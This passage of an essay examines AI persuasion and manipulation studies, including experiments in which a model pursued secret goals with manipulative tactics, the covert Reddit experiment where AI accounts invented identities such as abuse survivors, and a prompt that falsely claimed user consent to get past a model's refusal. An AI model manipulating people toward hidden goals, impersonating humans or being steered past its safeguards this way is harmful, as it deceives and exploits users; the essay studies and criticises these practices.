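In September 2026 the researchers went back to 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

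It is remarkable that a single 14-minute conversation had any effect after so long. But most of the change wore off, which should reassure anyone who feared that AI could permanently rewrite people's opinions. This is less reassuring for elections, because a campaign that reaches voters on the last weekend needs its effect to last only until they vote. People may also talk to AI every day, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would renew or strengthen the effect.

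Reaching those voters would be hard. The listeners in these experiments were paid to listen, and few people would give a campaign's chatbot 14 minutes without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, in mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is. The persuaders in the experiments were also strangers to the listeners. A friend or a family doctor might do much better than a debating champion. Human persuaders might also do better face to face, although earlier studies found that video makes political messages only slightly more persuasive.

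People could also learn to distrust AI's arguments. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Both findings could be right, since people can criticise an argument and still be persuaded by it.

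### Whether winning by reasons can wrong anyone

Whether the AI in these experiments treated its listeners well depends partly on why a large number of claims is persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several explanations but cannot tell from their data which is right. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. In both cases people are responding to reasons, as they should. But listeners might take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. An AI that persuades people this way exploits a mental shortcut, which comes close to manipulation even if every claim is true.

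Persuasion can go wrong even when the listener weighs every reason carefully. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, the philosopher Hugh Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob doubt her position. She thinks the facts don't justify that doubt, so she deliberately doesn't mention them.

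Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this information out, for fear that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

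Breakey argues that Anna has wronged Bob, even though she has told no lies and may be right about abortion. Bob agreed to a discussion, but not to let her choose which evidence he would see. She has treated his judgement as something to steer, when he is entitled to run his life by it. She may also have served him badly, since he may abandon a belief based on half the evidence when he hears the other half, and he will then have less reason to trust her.

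Bob can look things up, but he can't easily look for facts he doesn't know exist, and Anna has given him the impression that she has covered the subject. This weakens the objection that he is responsible for his own beliefs. Breakey accepts that the importance of Bob being right might justify Anna in a rare emergency, but points out that good results do not normally excuse overriding someone's consent. This seems correct, especially since everyone who manipulates others this way is confident of being right.

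The fifth condition excuses a lot of one-sided argument. Jurors know that a defence lawyer will not volunteer evidence against the client, and shoppers expect much the same of a salesman. An AI that argues openly for a political party could likewise leave out the other side's best points without manipulating anyone in Breakey's sense. If an assistant that people consult for neutral advice sent the same messages, those people would have a real grievance. Hiding the persuader's existence is a further problem, which experiments on covert persuasion show more clearly.

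Breakey also excuses persuaders who leave something out for lack of time. AI has a weaker claim to that excuse than any human being. A canvasser with two minutes on a doorstep has to choose what to say, but a system that makes 37 claims in one conversation could include a few that count against its position. The listener's attention is limited, but an honest persuader would use some of it to present the other side.

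An AI may have no beliefs, so it may not meet the second condition. But as with agents that lie in negotiations, the people who use it are still responsible. If a campaign manager tells an AI to leave out an awkward report, the manager is in Anna's position.

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, identify other ways in which persuading by reasons can wrong someone. On their account, someone rationally persuades another person if he intentionally changes her attitude only by giving reasons, and she changes it because she recognises some of them. They count only facts as reasons, so an AI that wins people over with false claims is not persuading them rationally in this sense. But even a persuader who sticks to facts can lead people into mistakes, harm them, interfere with their autonomy or treat them as less than equals.

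In one of their cases, Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne knows it has closed unexpectedly, but wants him to think it is open. She tells him truthfully that it is a weekday, that the shop normally opens at this hour and that nobody he has met today has said it is closed. Each fact is a real reason to think the shop is open, but together they deceive him. This is paltering, like Ruth's truthful remark about her car's engine, but Daphne does it by supplying more evidence. An AI with a huge store of true facts could do this for almost any false conclusion.

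Mitchell and Douglas also discuss a politician, first described by Claudia Mills, who talks about jobs in a conservative working-class district and saves his support for gay rights for a different rally. Mills thought this was acceptable, since nobody can cover everything in one speech. They reply that the politician is selecting what will win votes, which may not be what each audience most wants to know. AI would make this much easier, because it could give every voter a different speech. Persuasion can also be wrong because the persuader has no business interfering. A casual acquaintance who presses arguments on a woman deciding whether to continue a pregnancy does something wrong, even if the arguments are excellent.

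A related worry is that persuasion can crowd out a person's own thinking. The philosopher George Tsai argues that offering reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of someone's ability to reason and interferes with their reasoning. *Paternalistic persuasion* counters that giving someone arguments, without manipulation, is not paternalistic. A flood of instant replies is a difficult case for both views because it consists of arguments but may leave no time to think about them. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether this had happened to their listeners. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, but AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders only 5%. This suggests that people thought about what the AI told them at least as much as what the human persuaders did.

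Anna would wrong Bob even if she argued badly, so none of these objections is to skill at persuasion itself. But skill makes the wrong more serious, because a skilled persuader succeeds more often and with more people.

### When being convinced proves less

People normally treat being convinced as a sign that something is true. This is sensible as long as true claims are easier to argue convincingly than false ones. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, Deller (2026) argues that AI could destroy this advantage. Deller assumes that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training may keep it from becoming reliably truthful.

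Suppose Ruth is reading about a proposed congestion charge and has no idea whether it would reduce traffic. She knows from experience that arguments convince her of 80% of the true claims she considers but only 20% of the false ones. If the arguments convince her that the charge would reduce traffic, she can be 80% confident that it would. Now suppose that AI writes most of the arguments she reads, and that these convince her of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Being convinced should then leave her only about 51% confident. In general, if she starts undecided, and true claims convince her with probability *t* and false ones with probability *f*, her confidence after being convinced should be *t*/(*t* + *f*).

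Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. A wall that looks red is probably red, but if you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance is weak evidence of its colour, though it may still be red. Similarly, Ruth has learned that her being convinced is poor evidence for the congestion charge, but she has learned nothing against the charge itself. Deller thinks this could affect beliefs based on argument in general, because people often won't know whether AI produced an argument they heard. Highly persuasive AI could also encourage motivated reasoning, since anyone could get an excellent case for whatever they already wanted to believe.

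Specialists may have the most to lose. Until now, an economist who found a new argument in economics convincing had good reason to take it seriously, because years of training had made her hard to fool. If AI could fool her as easily as anyone else, economists would lose one of their main ways of noticing their mistakes.

Hackenburg's experiments support part of this argument. Listeners could not reliably tell true claims from false ones, and when that is so, being convinced of a claim is not evidence that it is true. But AI outperformed good human persuaders by only a few points, which is far from being able to convince anyone of anything. The researchers also counted true and false factual claims but did not test whether AI could argue as well for a false conclusion as for a true one.

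McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, is less worried about rationality, arguing that people also lie and get things wrong, and that changing one's mind in response to a good argument seems rational wherever the argument came from. This is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss arguments just because a machine wrote them. It doesn't fully answer Deller, who worries that false arguments could become more convincing than even skilled human liars can make them. McKenna also doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people, because people are naturally alert to signs that someone is misleading them. The listeners' failure to notice inaccurate claims is evidence against relying on that alertness.

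People can still protect themselves when they can check a claim some other way. Daniel can ring the garage about Ruth's car instead of judging how convincing she is. AI can also help people check facts, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI's overall effect on human reasoning will probably be good. It also lists two opposite dangers, extremely persuasive AI and stubborn resistance to persuasion. Someone who responds to Deller's problem by ignoring every argument would avoid being misled by false ones, but would also stop learning from true ones. History gives little reason to think that the beliefs they were left with would be mostly true.

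### Who gains

The most obvious winners are organisations that already spend a great deal on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that large companies, well-funded campaigns and governments could get better results by using AI instead of the professionals they now employ. Small organisations could gain too, since a local hospice that could never afford canvassers might be able to afford an AI fundraiser. The donation figures suggest that the hospice would even gain more per conversation, going from nothing to about 21p, while a large charity that replaced its canvassers would go from about 7p to 21p.

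But the large charity can start many more conversations, because it has the mailing lists, the advertising budget and a name that people recognise. If everyone's persuader is equally good, the outcome depends more on how many people each charity can reach. So cheap AI would help the hospice raise money but might not help it catch up. It might make the most difference in small contests, such as a campaign to save a library, where nobody can reach many people and only the council's side has professional advocates.

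Equal access among users would also leave a great deal of power with the companies that supply the models. Suppose two campaigns use the same AI, one for the congestion charge and one against it. If the company has trained the model to argue fluently for the charge but hedge when arguing against it, the campaign against the charge has a disadvantage that it cannot overcome by spending more and may never detect. Hackenburg and colleagues give this as a second way persuasive AI could concentrate influence. *Artificial Influence* raised a similar concern in 2023, that people's beliefs might come to depend on the beliefs of the few who run these systems.

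McKenna's main worry is also about suppliers. People can't think of every argument for themselves, so they depend on what McKenna calls a marketplace of arguments, in which friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks supply the reasons that everyone else uses. This marketplace works well when it offers a fair sample of the good arguments on each side. Adding to the supply takes people time and effort, but an AI company can produce large numbers of "arguers for hire" in minutes. Very few companies have the resources to build the best models, and they could determine which arguments most people hear. McKenna argues this would be a problem even if their intentions were good, and even if AI were no more persuasive than people.

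A company could try to avoid this by letting its models argue equally well for anything. That would keep the company out of political disputes, but its models would also make excellent cases for false conclusions, which is the problem Deller raises. If the company allowed its models to argue only for what is true, it would have to decide what is true. McKenna gives the example of a health authority that uses persuasive AI to promote a new vaccine, which people will see as public information if they trust the vaccine and as propaganda if they don't. If persuasion were permitted only in a good cause, people would argue instead about whether the cause is good.

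It is easier to agree on whether individual claims are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, if people can absorb so much information and it is more accurate than what they would otherwise have heard. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so an AI that is right 90% of the time might improve on a leaflet that is right half the time. Listeners can't enforce accuracy because they don't notice inaccurate claims, whereas Diplomacy players could at least see a betrayal when the orders appeared. Responsibility for accuracy therefore falls mostly on the companies that train the models and the organisations that use them.

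If true claims persuade about as well as false ones, an AI that replaces its false claims with true ones should remain almost as persuasive, as long as it has enough true ones to use. A campaign with few facts on its side would lose more of its persuasive power, as it should. But the same finding means that such a campaign has a strong incentive to let its AI invent claims.

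## Manipulation in a laboratory and on Reddit: consent and concealment

Listeners in the persuasion experiments could at least weigh the AI's arguments and reject them. Manipulation is supposed to be worse because it gets round a person's judgement, but philosophers disagree about how it does so and why that is wrong. Two cases help to distinguish their theories. In one, Google DeepMind paid volunteers to talk to a model that had a secret goal and, in some conversations, instructions to manipulate them. The company explained this to them afterwards. In the other, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post replies in a Reddit forum where members share their opinions and invite people to argue against them. The members had not invited machines to reply, and nobody told them that machines were doing so.

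### Telling a model to manipulate people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Most then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges and gave their opinion again.

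The researchers always gave the model a secret goal, such as turning the person against the policy or towards the riskier fund. In one version they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, while in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. About a third of the participants did not talk to the model and instead read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

The researchers also tested whether people would act on their new opinions. In the policy experiments, for example, people could sign a petition and give part of a bonus, $3 in the US, to a civic group. The group, the funds and the supplements were all fictitious. The experiment ended with a video and a written explanation, then a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood.

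An automated judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, maligning other groups, false promises and false urgency. The judge found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers had asked for such tactics. The model also sometimes manipulated people without being told to, as 8.8% of its replies contained at least one tactic when it had only a secret goal.

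Using these tactics more often did not reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, it changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign petitions, but instructions to manipulate made little difference. On investments, the instructions helped it strengthen opinions that people already leaned towards, but did not help it reverse them or get people to invest their bonuses. On supplements, the instructions helped it reverse people's preferences. Without the instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

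Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it disparaged others or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Results in India differed from those in both the UK and the US on most measures.

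### A secret goal may be enough

Gemini had a secret goal in every conversation, so these experiments can't show the effect of the goal itself. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included an AI agent without a secret goal. In the study, 233 people imagined making decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying something excessive or blaming oneself for a quarrel. Participants talked to a helpful agent, an agent that secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option, or an agent with the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

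| People who switched to a harmful option | Purchases | Personal conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful agent | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Agent with a secret aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Agent with a secret aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the helpful agent and 62.3% with the agent that had a secret aim, which would narrow the gap from 33 points to about 26. The decisions were also imaginary, so a bad choice had no real consequences. Part of the gap reflects the helpful agent's good advice rather than harm done by the others. Even so, the agents with secret aims clearly led many people to worse choices.

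The list of tactics added nothing to this effect, but it may have made the agent's hidden aim easier to notice. In the purchase decisions, 28.9% of the people who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13.2% of those whose agent had just a secret aim. Most people in both groups still rated their agent as helpful.

A company that checks its model only for guilt trips and false urgency would therefore miss much of the danger. A model that pursues the wrong goal in a pleasant, reasonable tone can do about as much harm and may attract less suspicion.

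### The experiment on r/changemyview

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has almost four million members. Someone posts an opinion, others argue against it, and if a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster gives it an award called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post replies there. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they produced each comment. Language models wrote 16 possible replies to a post, and another model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and an account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

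The researchers tested three kinds of reply. Models wrote the generic replies from the post alone. For personalised replies, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The remaining replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for guessing these personal details. In them, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so it should not worry about ethics or privacy. They were also deceiving the users, and presumably included the false claim because the model might otherwise have refused.

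Many of the comments used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several. An account called flippitjiBBer claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape at 15. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* adds invented doctors, lawyers and veterans, and a supposed former surrogate mother who opposed a ban on paid surrogacy.

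### How persuasive the accounts were

According to the draft, 18.0% of personalised replies won a delta, compared with 16.8% of generic ones, 9.0% of those from the specially trained model and 2.7% of those from human commenters. The personalised replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters. But going through people's posting histories, the most intrusive part of the experiment, improved the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

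The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the researchers analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on. The rest had disappeared from the forum. If people who deleted their posts were less likely to have changed their minds, leaving them out would raise the success rate. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. That figure probably includes follow-up comments and comments on deleted posts, so it may be too low, but it is still nearly three times the human rate.

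The human comments also included hastily written ones, whereas each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. The AI system skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events, but people did not have to. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, complain that the researchers did not account for other bots and trolls on the forum, or for how its awards work. Some of the posters the AI persuaded may themselves have been AI.

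The invented identities are an even bigger problem for the results. A reader who gave a delta to an AI posing as a rape survivor may have been responding to the argument or to the testimony, and the reported rates don't separate the two. The experiment shows that an AI free to lie about who it is can win over strangers in a real forum, but not how well it would have done by argument alone.

### What the moderators, the university and Reddit said

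The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after collecting their data, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation that revealing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but believed the importance of the subject justified it.

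The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. One of them told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first, but that this team had manipulated its members instead of just observing them. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the study would be disproportionate to the value of its findings.

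According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the experiment. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow all of the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. The committee now plans to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before anyone experiments on them.

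Reddit reacted more strongly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

The researchers had earlier defended their comments in a Reddit post, saying that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. That is hard to believe, because one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, according to The Decoder.

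### Three theories of manipulation

Ruth sighed about her lost Saturday, and Daniel bought the car out of guilt. Philosophers can agree that she manipulated him and still disagree about why her behaviour counts as manipulation.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, in a way the person does not and could not easily notice. People are always influenced by something, but they can usually reflect on the influence and take it into account. They cannot do this when the influence is hidden, so the decision is less their own. On this view, Ruth manipulates Daniel only if he fails to see what the sigh is for.

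Critics reply that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are usually obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use such tactics openly have tried to hide them and failed. That does not fit the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a teenager who nags for a new phone and has nothing to hide. In their reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock argue that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. If so, only experiments can show whether online manipulation makes people less autonomous.

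The philosopher Robert Noggle thinks that manipulators try to make another person's mental states go wrong. A belief goes wrong when it is false, an emotion when it doesn't suit the situation, and attention when it settles on something that hardly matters to the choice. Daniel owes Ruth nothing for her Saturday, so his guilt is misplaced, and she has manipulated him even if he sees what she is doing. On this account, manipulation is wrong for much the same reason as lying, because it deliberately makes someone worse at deciding. Nagging is a problem for this account too, since a worn-out parent who buys the phone may have no false beliefs or unsuitable feelings.

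Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. Manipulators choose whatever will produce the result they want, without caring whether it gives the other person a good reason. Ruth would have talked about airbags if she had thought they would work better than guilt. Her remark is wrong because of this indifference, whether or not Daniel notices it and whatever he ends up feeling.

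### Where the theories disagree

| Was it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: a model using guilt and fear for a secret goal | Yes | Yes, if the guilt or fear was misplaced | Yes |
| Laboratory: a model giving accurate facts for a secret goal | Probably | Only if people wrongly thought it was neutral, or the facts misled them | Yes |
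| Reddit: a sound argument from an undisclosed AI | Doubtful | Only if it relied on people thinking it was human | Depends on how the reply was chosen |
| Reddit: an invented life story | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The invented life stories were wrong under all three theories. Readers could not easily have discovered that an AI had made up flippitjiBBer's story. They formed a false belief about what a survivor thought, and the story gave them no real evidence because no survivor had written it.

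The theories disagree about the model that had a secret goal but used accurate facts. If it truthfully tells someone how well the riskier fund has done, there may be little to object to on Noggle's account, apart from the false impression that the adviser is neutral. There is much more to object to on Klenk's account, because the researchers chose in advance which fund the model should recommend, without asking which one would suit the person. They did care about accuracy, since they told the model not to make things up. But accurate reasons for a choice made in advance can still leave someone with the wrong investment, as Breakey's example of Anna and the facts she left out suggests.

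Klenk's theory seems to fit this case best. It also explains why the special tactics mattered so little in both laboratory experiments. If the basic fault in manipulation is indifference to whether the advice is good for the person, guilt trips are only one way to manipulate, and not always the most effective.

The case of a sound argument from an undisclosed AI is harder for all three theories. Suppose someone posts that physics teachers should earn more than English teachers, and an AI account replies that this would damage cooperation in schools. The poster can see the argument, knows it is meant to change his mind, and asked for that. If he would have found it just as convincing from a machine, the secret did not affect his decision. Klenk would want to know how the system chose the reply. The model trained on past winners had learned to produce whatever wins deltas, which is clearly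 careless. But a human member who argues any side to collect deltas is careless in the same way, and few people would call every competitive debater a manipulator.

Yet many members were angry about the secrecy itself. Their complaint makes more sense as one about consent than about manipulation.

### What people had agreed to

DeepMind's volunteers had agreed to take part in research, but not to be manipulated. Some thought they were testing an investment platform, and others thought a real charity was involved. The researchers used invented products and kept the deception within limits that an ethics board supervised. A participant could still object to having his fears played on, but he had entrusted himself to the researchers for a short time, and they told him the truth before he left.

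The Reddit users were in almost the reverse position. They had agreed to let strangers try to change their minds, which most people haven't, but they had not agreed to take part in research or to deal with a machine that pretended to be a person. Cicero's opponents hadn't agreed to deal with such a machine either, and didn't know they were doing so.

Reddit users' pseudonyms do not excuse concealing the AI from them. Like online poker players, they had agreed to deal with anonymous people, not machines, and their rules banned undisclosed AI.

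People can also have good reasons to want to know whether they are talking to a machine, even if the argument they are reading is sound. Alpert and Adams point out that we can ask a human persuader what he wants and decide whether to trust him, while a program's reasons for saying something are obscure. Someone who spends an evening writing a careful reply may also hope to persuade another person, or to be understood by one. If the other account is a machine collecting data, that evening was wasted, however good the machine's arguments were. The discovery could be much worse for someone who had been discussing sexual violence.

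The harm also extends to people who never encountered the accounts. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. A survivor who posts there now may have to convince readers that she is a real person.

The researchers were probably right that announcing the AI in every comment would have changed the experiment, but they could still have asked the moderators for permission, or recruited members who agreed in advance that some unnamed accounts might be AI over the next few months. The Decoder reports that they apparently knew the moderators would refuse. That was a reason to find another design rather than go ahead without asking. OpenAI had already studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without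 experimenting on its members.

### Whether people do all this already

People lied about their lives on Reddit and salespeople used guilt long before language models existed. If a human could have written every one of these comments, it may seem odd to object that a machine wrote them.

This shows that the wrong is old, but not that it is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of subtle influence with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway train. He uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors, so that the rival will be late for his interview. Jones isn't excused just because everyone on the train gets bumped. Likewise, nobody is entitled to aim more guilt trips and tall stories at a particular person just because people can't escape them altogether.

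Susser and colleagues think technology also makes manipulation worse. Companies can collect enough information about someone to find personal weaknesses, and an app can adjust to that person in real time, which a billboard can't do. The Reddit experiment gives this argument little support, since personalised replies did hardly any better than generic ones. Guessing that someone is a 30-year-old progressive from Ohio may reveal too little. A system with years of private messages might do better, but neither case involved one.

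The more convincing difference is that deception takes much less effort with AI. Someone who pretends to be a rape survivor has to invent the story, keep it consistent and live with having told it, which deters most people most of the time. The Zurich team ran 34 accounts and could generate a new character for any argument. Neither laboratory experiment compared the AI with human manipulators, so they don't show whether it is more skilful than a good salesman. Even if it isn't, it could do a great deal of harm because it takes so little effort to use.

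The idea that machines could control people below the level of awareness has much less support. Critics of advertising have long made a similar claim. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the consumer to a man assailed by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash another. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the power of subliminal advertising and hypnosis almost certainly "wildly exaggerated", and cites Michael Phillips, who argued from a large body of evidence in 1997 that critics vastly overestimate what advertising can do.

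Both in the laboratory and on Reddit, people consciously read the messages meant to influence them, and many remained unconvinced. A law or theory that defined manipulation only as influence that bypasses reasoning altogether would therefore miss both cases. A friendly adviser who gives plausible reasons for the wrong choice is a more realistic danger than subliminal influence.

### Whether a label would solve the problem

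Labelling everything that an AI writes would address secrecy, but labels do not seem to make AI much less persuasive. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o argued against beliefs held by 955 people, and reduced them whether or not people recognised it as AI. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, apparently describing the same experiment, concludes that a compelling message matters most. The labelling study that Hackenburg and colleagues cited also suggests that labels do little to reduce persuasion.

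An AI label might even help a persuader. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports on Stanford research suggesting that people may find an argument more credible from an AI than from a human they would have ignored. This is plausible for politics, where people often assume that a human opponent has an agenda but may be slower to ask what the AI's owner wants.

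These findings concern arguments that anyone could make. A label would weaken a story far more if the story depends on who is telling it. Few readers would be moved by "I'm a male survivor" if the comment were labelled as written by a program. Labels would therefore have stopped the worst of the Reddit deception while leaving the ordinary arguments about as persuasive as before, which is a good reason to require them.

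This also weakens the researchers' excuse for secrecy. If people respond to labelled arguments in much the same way, a team could learn a lot about AI persuasion from people who know an AI wrote what they are reading. The team would still need a forum that allowed AI comments, and it could not measure how well an AI passes for human. But the Zurich researchers said they wanted to study persuasion where people ask for arguments against their views, and they did not need to invent a rape survivor to do that.

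Labelling the AI as an AI would have done little to protect participants in the laboratory. They already knew they were talking to one, but not what it was trying to make them do, and it changed many of their minds. A more useful notice would disclose the AI's instructions, for example "This assistant has been told to recommend the riskier fund." None of these experiments tested such a notice, and people might ignore it as they ignore most small print, but those who read it would know what to be suspicious of.

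Even this notice would rule out manipulation under only one of the three theories. Susser and colleagues hold that an influence is no longer manipulation if people can see it and take it into account. Under the other two theories, the assistant would still manipulate someone by frightening them about missing the chance of a lifetime, because the fear would still be misplaced and the assistant's owner would still be indifferent to whether the fund suited them. Similarly, Ruth could announce that she was about to make Daniel feel guilty, and he might still buy the car.

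Labels also rely on people to disclose their use of AI honestly, including those least likely to do so. The Zurich researchers wrote that no forum member ever suggested that AI might have written the comments they posted for the experiment. Alpert and Adams report that Reddit itself removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though it is unclear when. The other 13 remained until the moderators acted, and the moderators knew about the experiment only because the researchers had told them.

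## Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs: persuasion for the person's own good

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the work of people plotting in secret. Some such plots were real, but many popular theories are false. Psychologists long doubted that evidence could shift these beliefs, because believers seemed to hold them to satisfy needs such as security or feeling unique. In 2024 researchers reported that an AI had changed many believers' minds in about eight minutes by responding to the evidence they gave. Unlike the Reddit accounts, it did not pretend to be human, and nearly all of its claims that a fact-checker examined were true. If using superior persuasive skill on people for their own good is ever acceptable, it should be acceptable here.

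### Answering each believer's own evidence

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers analysed only participants who leaned towards believing their theory.

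One participant wrote that the moon landings were fake because the Van Allen belts, zones of radiation around the Earth, would have killed the astronauts. A leaflet about why the flag seems to wave would not have answered that argument. The model could begin with the radiation because it received each participant's reasons, along with their rating. It was instructed to "very effectively persuade" that person to stop believing the theory. After three rounds of messages, participants rated the same sentence again. A control group talked to the model about healthcare, firefighters, or cats and dogs.

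Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. That is about a fifth of the original belief, so someone who started at 80 would typically finish near 64. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group, so most people still leaned towards believing. Belief fell by only about six points among those who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

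The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months. They found no sign that the effect had faded, although about a third of participants did not return for the two-month check. Two months may be too short to call the change permanent. Among the British participants who discussed policies with AI, most of the change in opinion had disappeared after five to ten months.

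A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

In 2026 the journal *Science* alerted readers that the study's researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released that September cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. So the main finding looks sound, though the detailed figures above come from the original article and may change slightly.

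### Why the conversations work

*Just the Facts* found that facts seem to account for most of the persuasive effect. Specific facts also help in debunking more generally. PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis of many earlier studies, in which examining a theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism.

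Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether a more strategic approach would do better. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. Some talked to an AI that tailored its information to their claims, and others to one that also appealed to their values. Both versions reduced belief more than simply telling people they were wrong, but the two did not differ significantly.

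Seeing a machine as an authority doesn't seem to be why people give in, either. The conversations that PsyPost described, which reduced belief by about 12 points on average, also worked when the researchers introduced the chatbot as an "expert". Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that conversations about health-related theories worked even though people saw the chatbot as an AI.

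The method also works on old and new theories. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, applied it to beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, used it in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, when many facts were still coming out.

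This suggests that the AI succeeds less by social cunning than by knowing a great deal and applying it to what the person said. A well-informed human could do the same, but would need to know about subjects as varied as radiation belts, voting machines and the Kennedy assassination, and stay calm while discussing them.

### The case for patient correction

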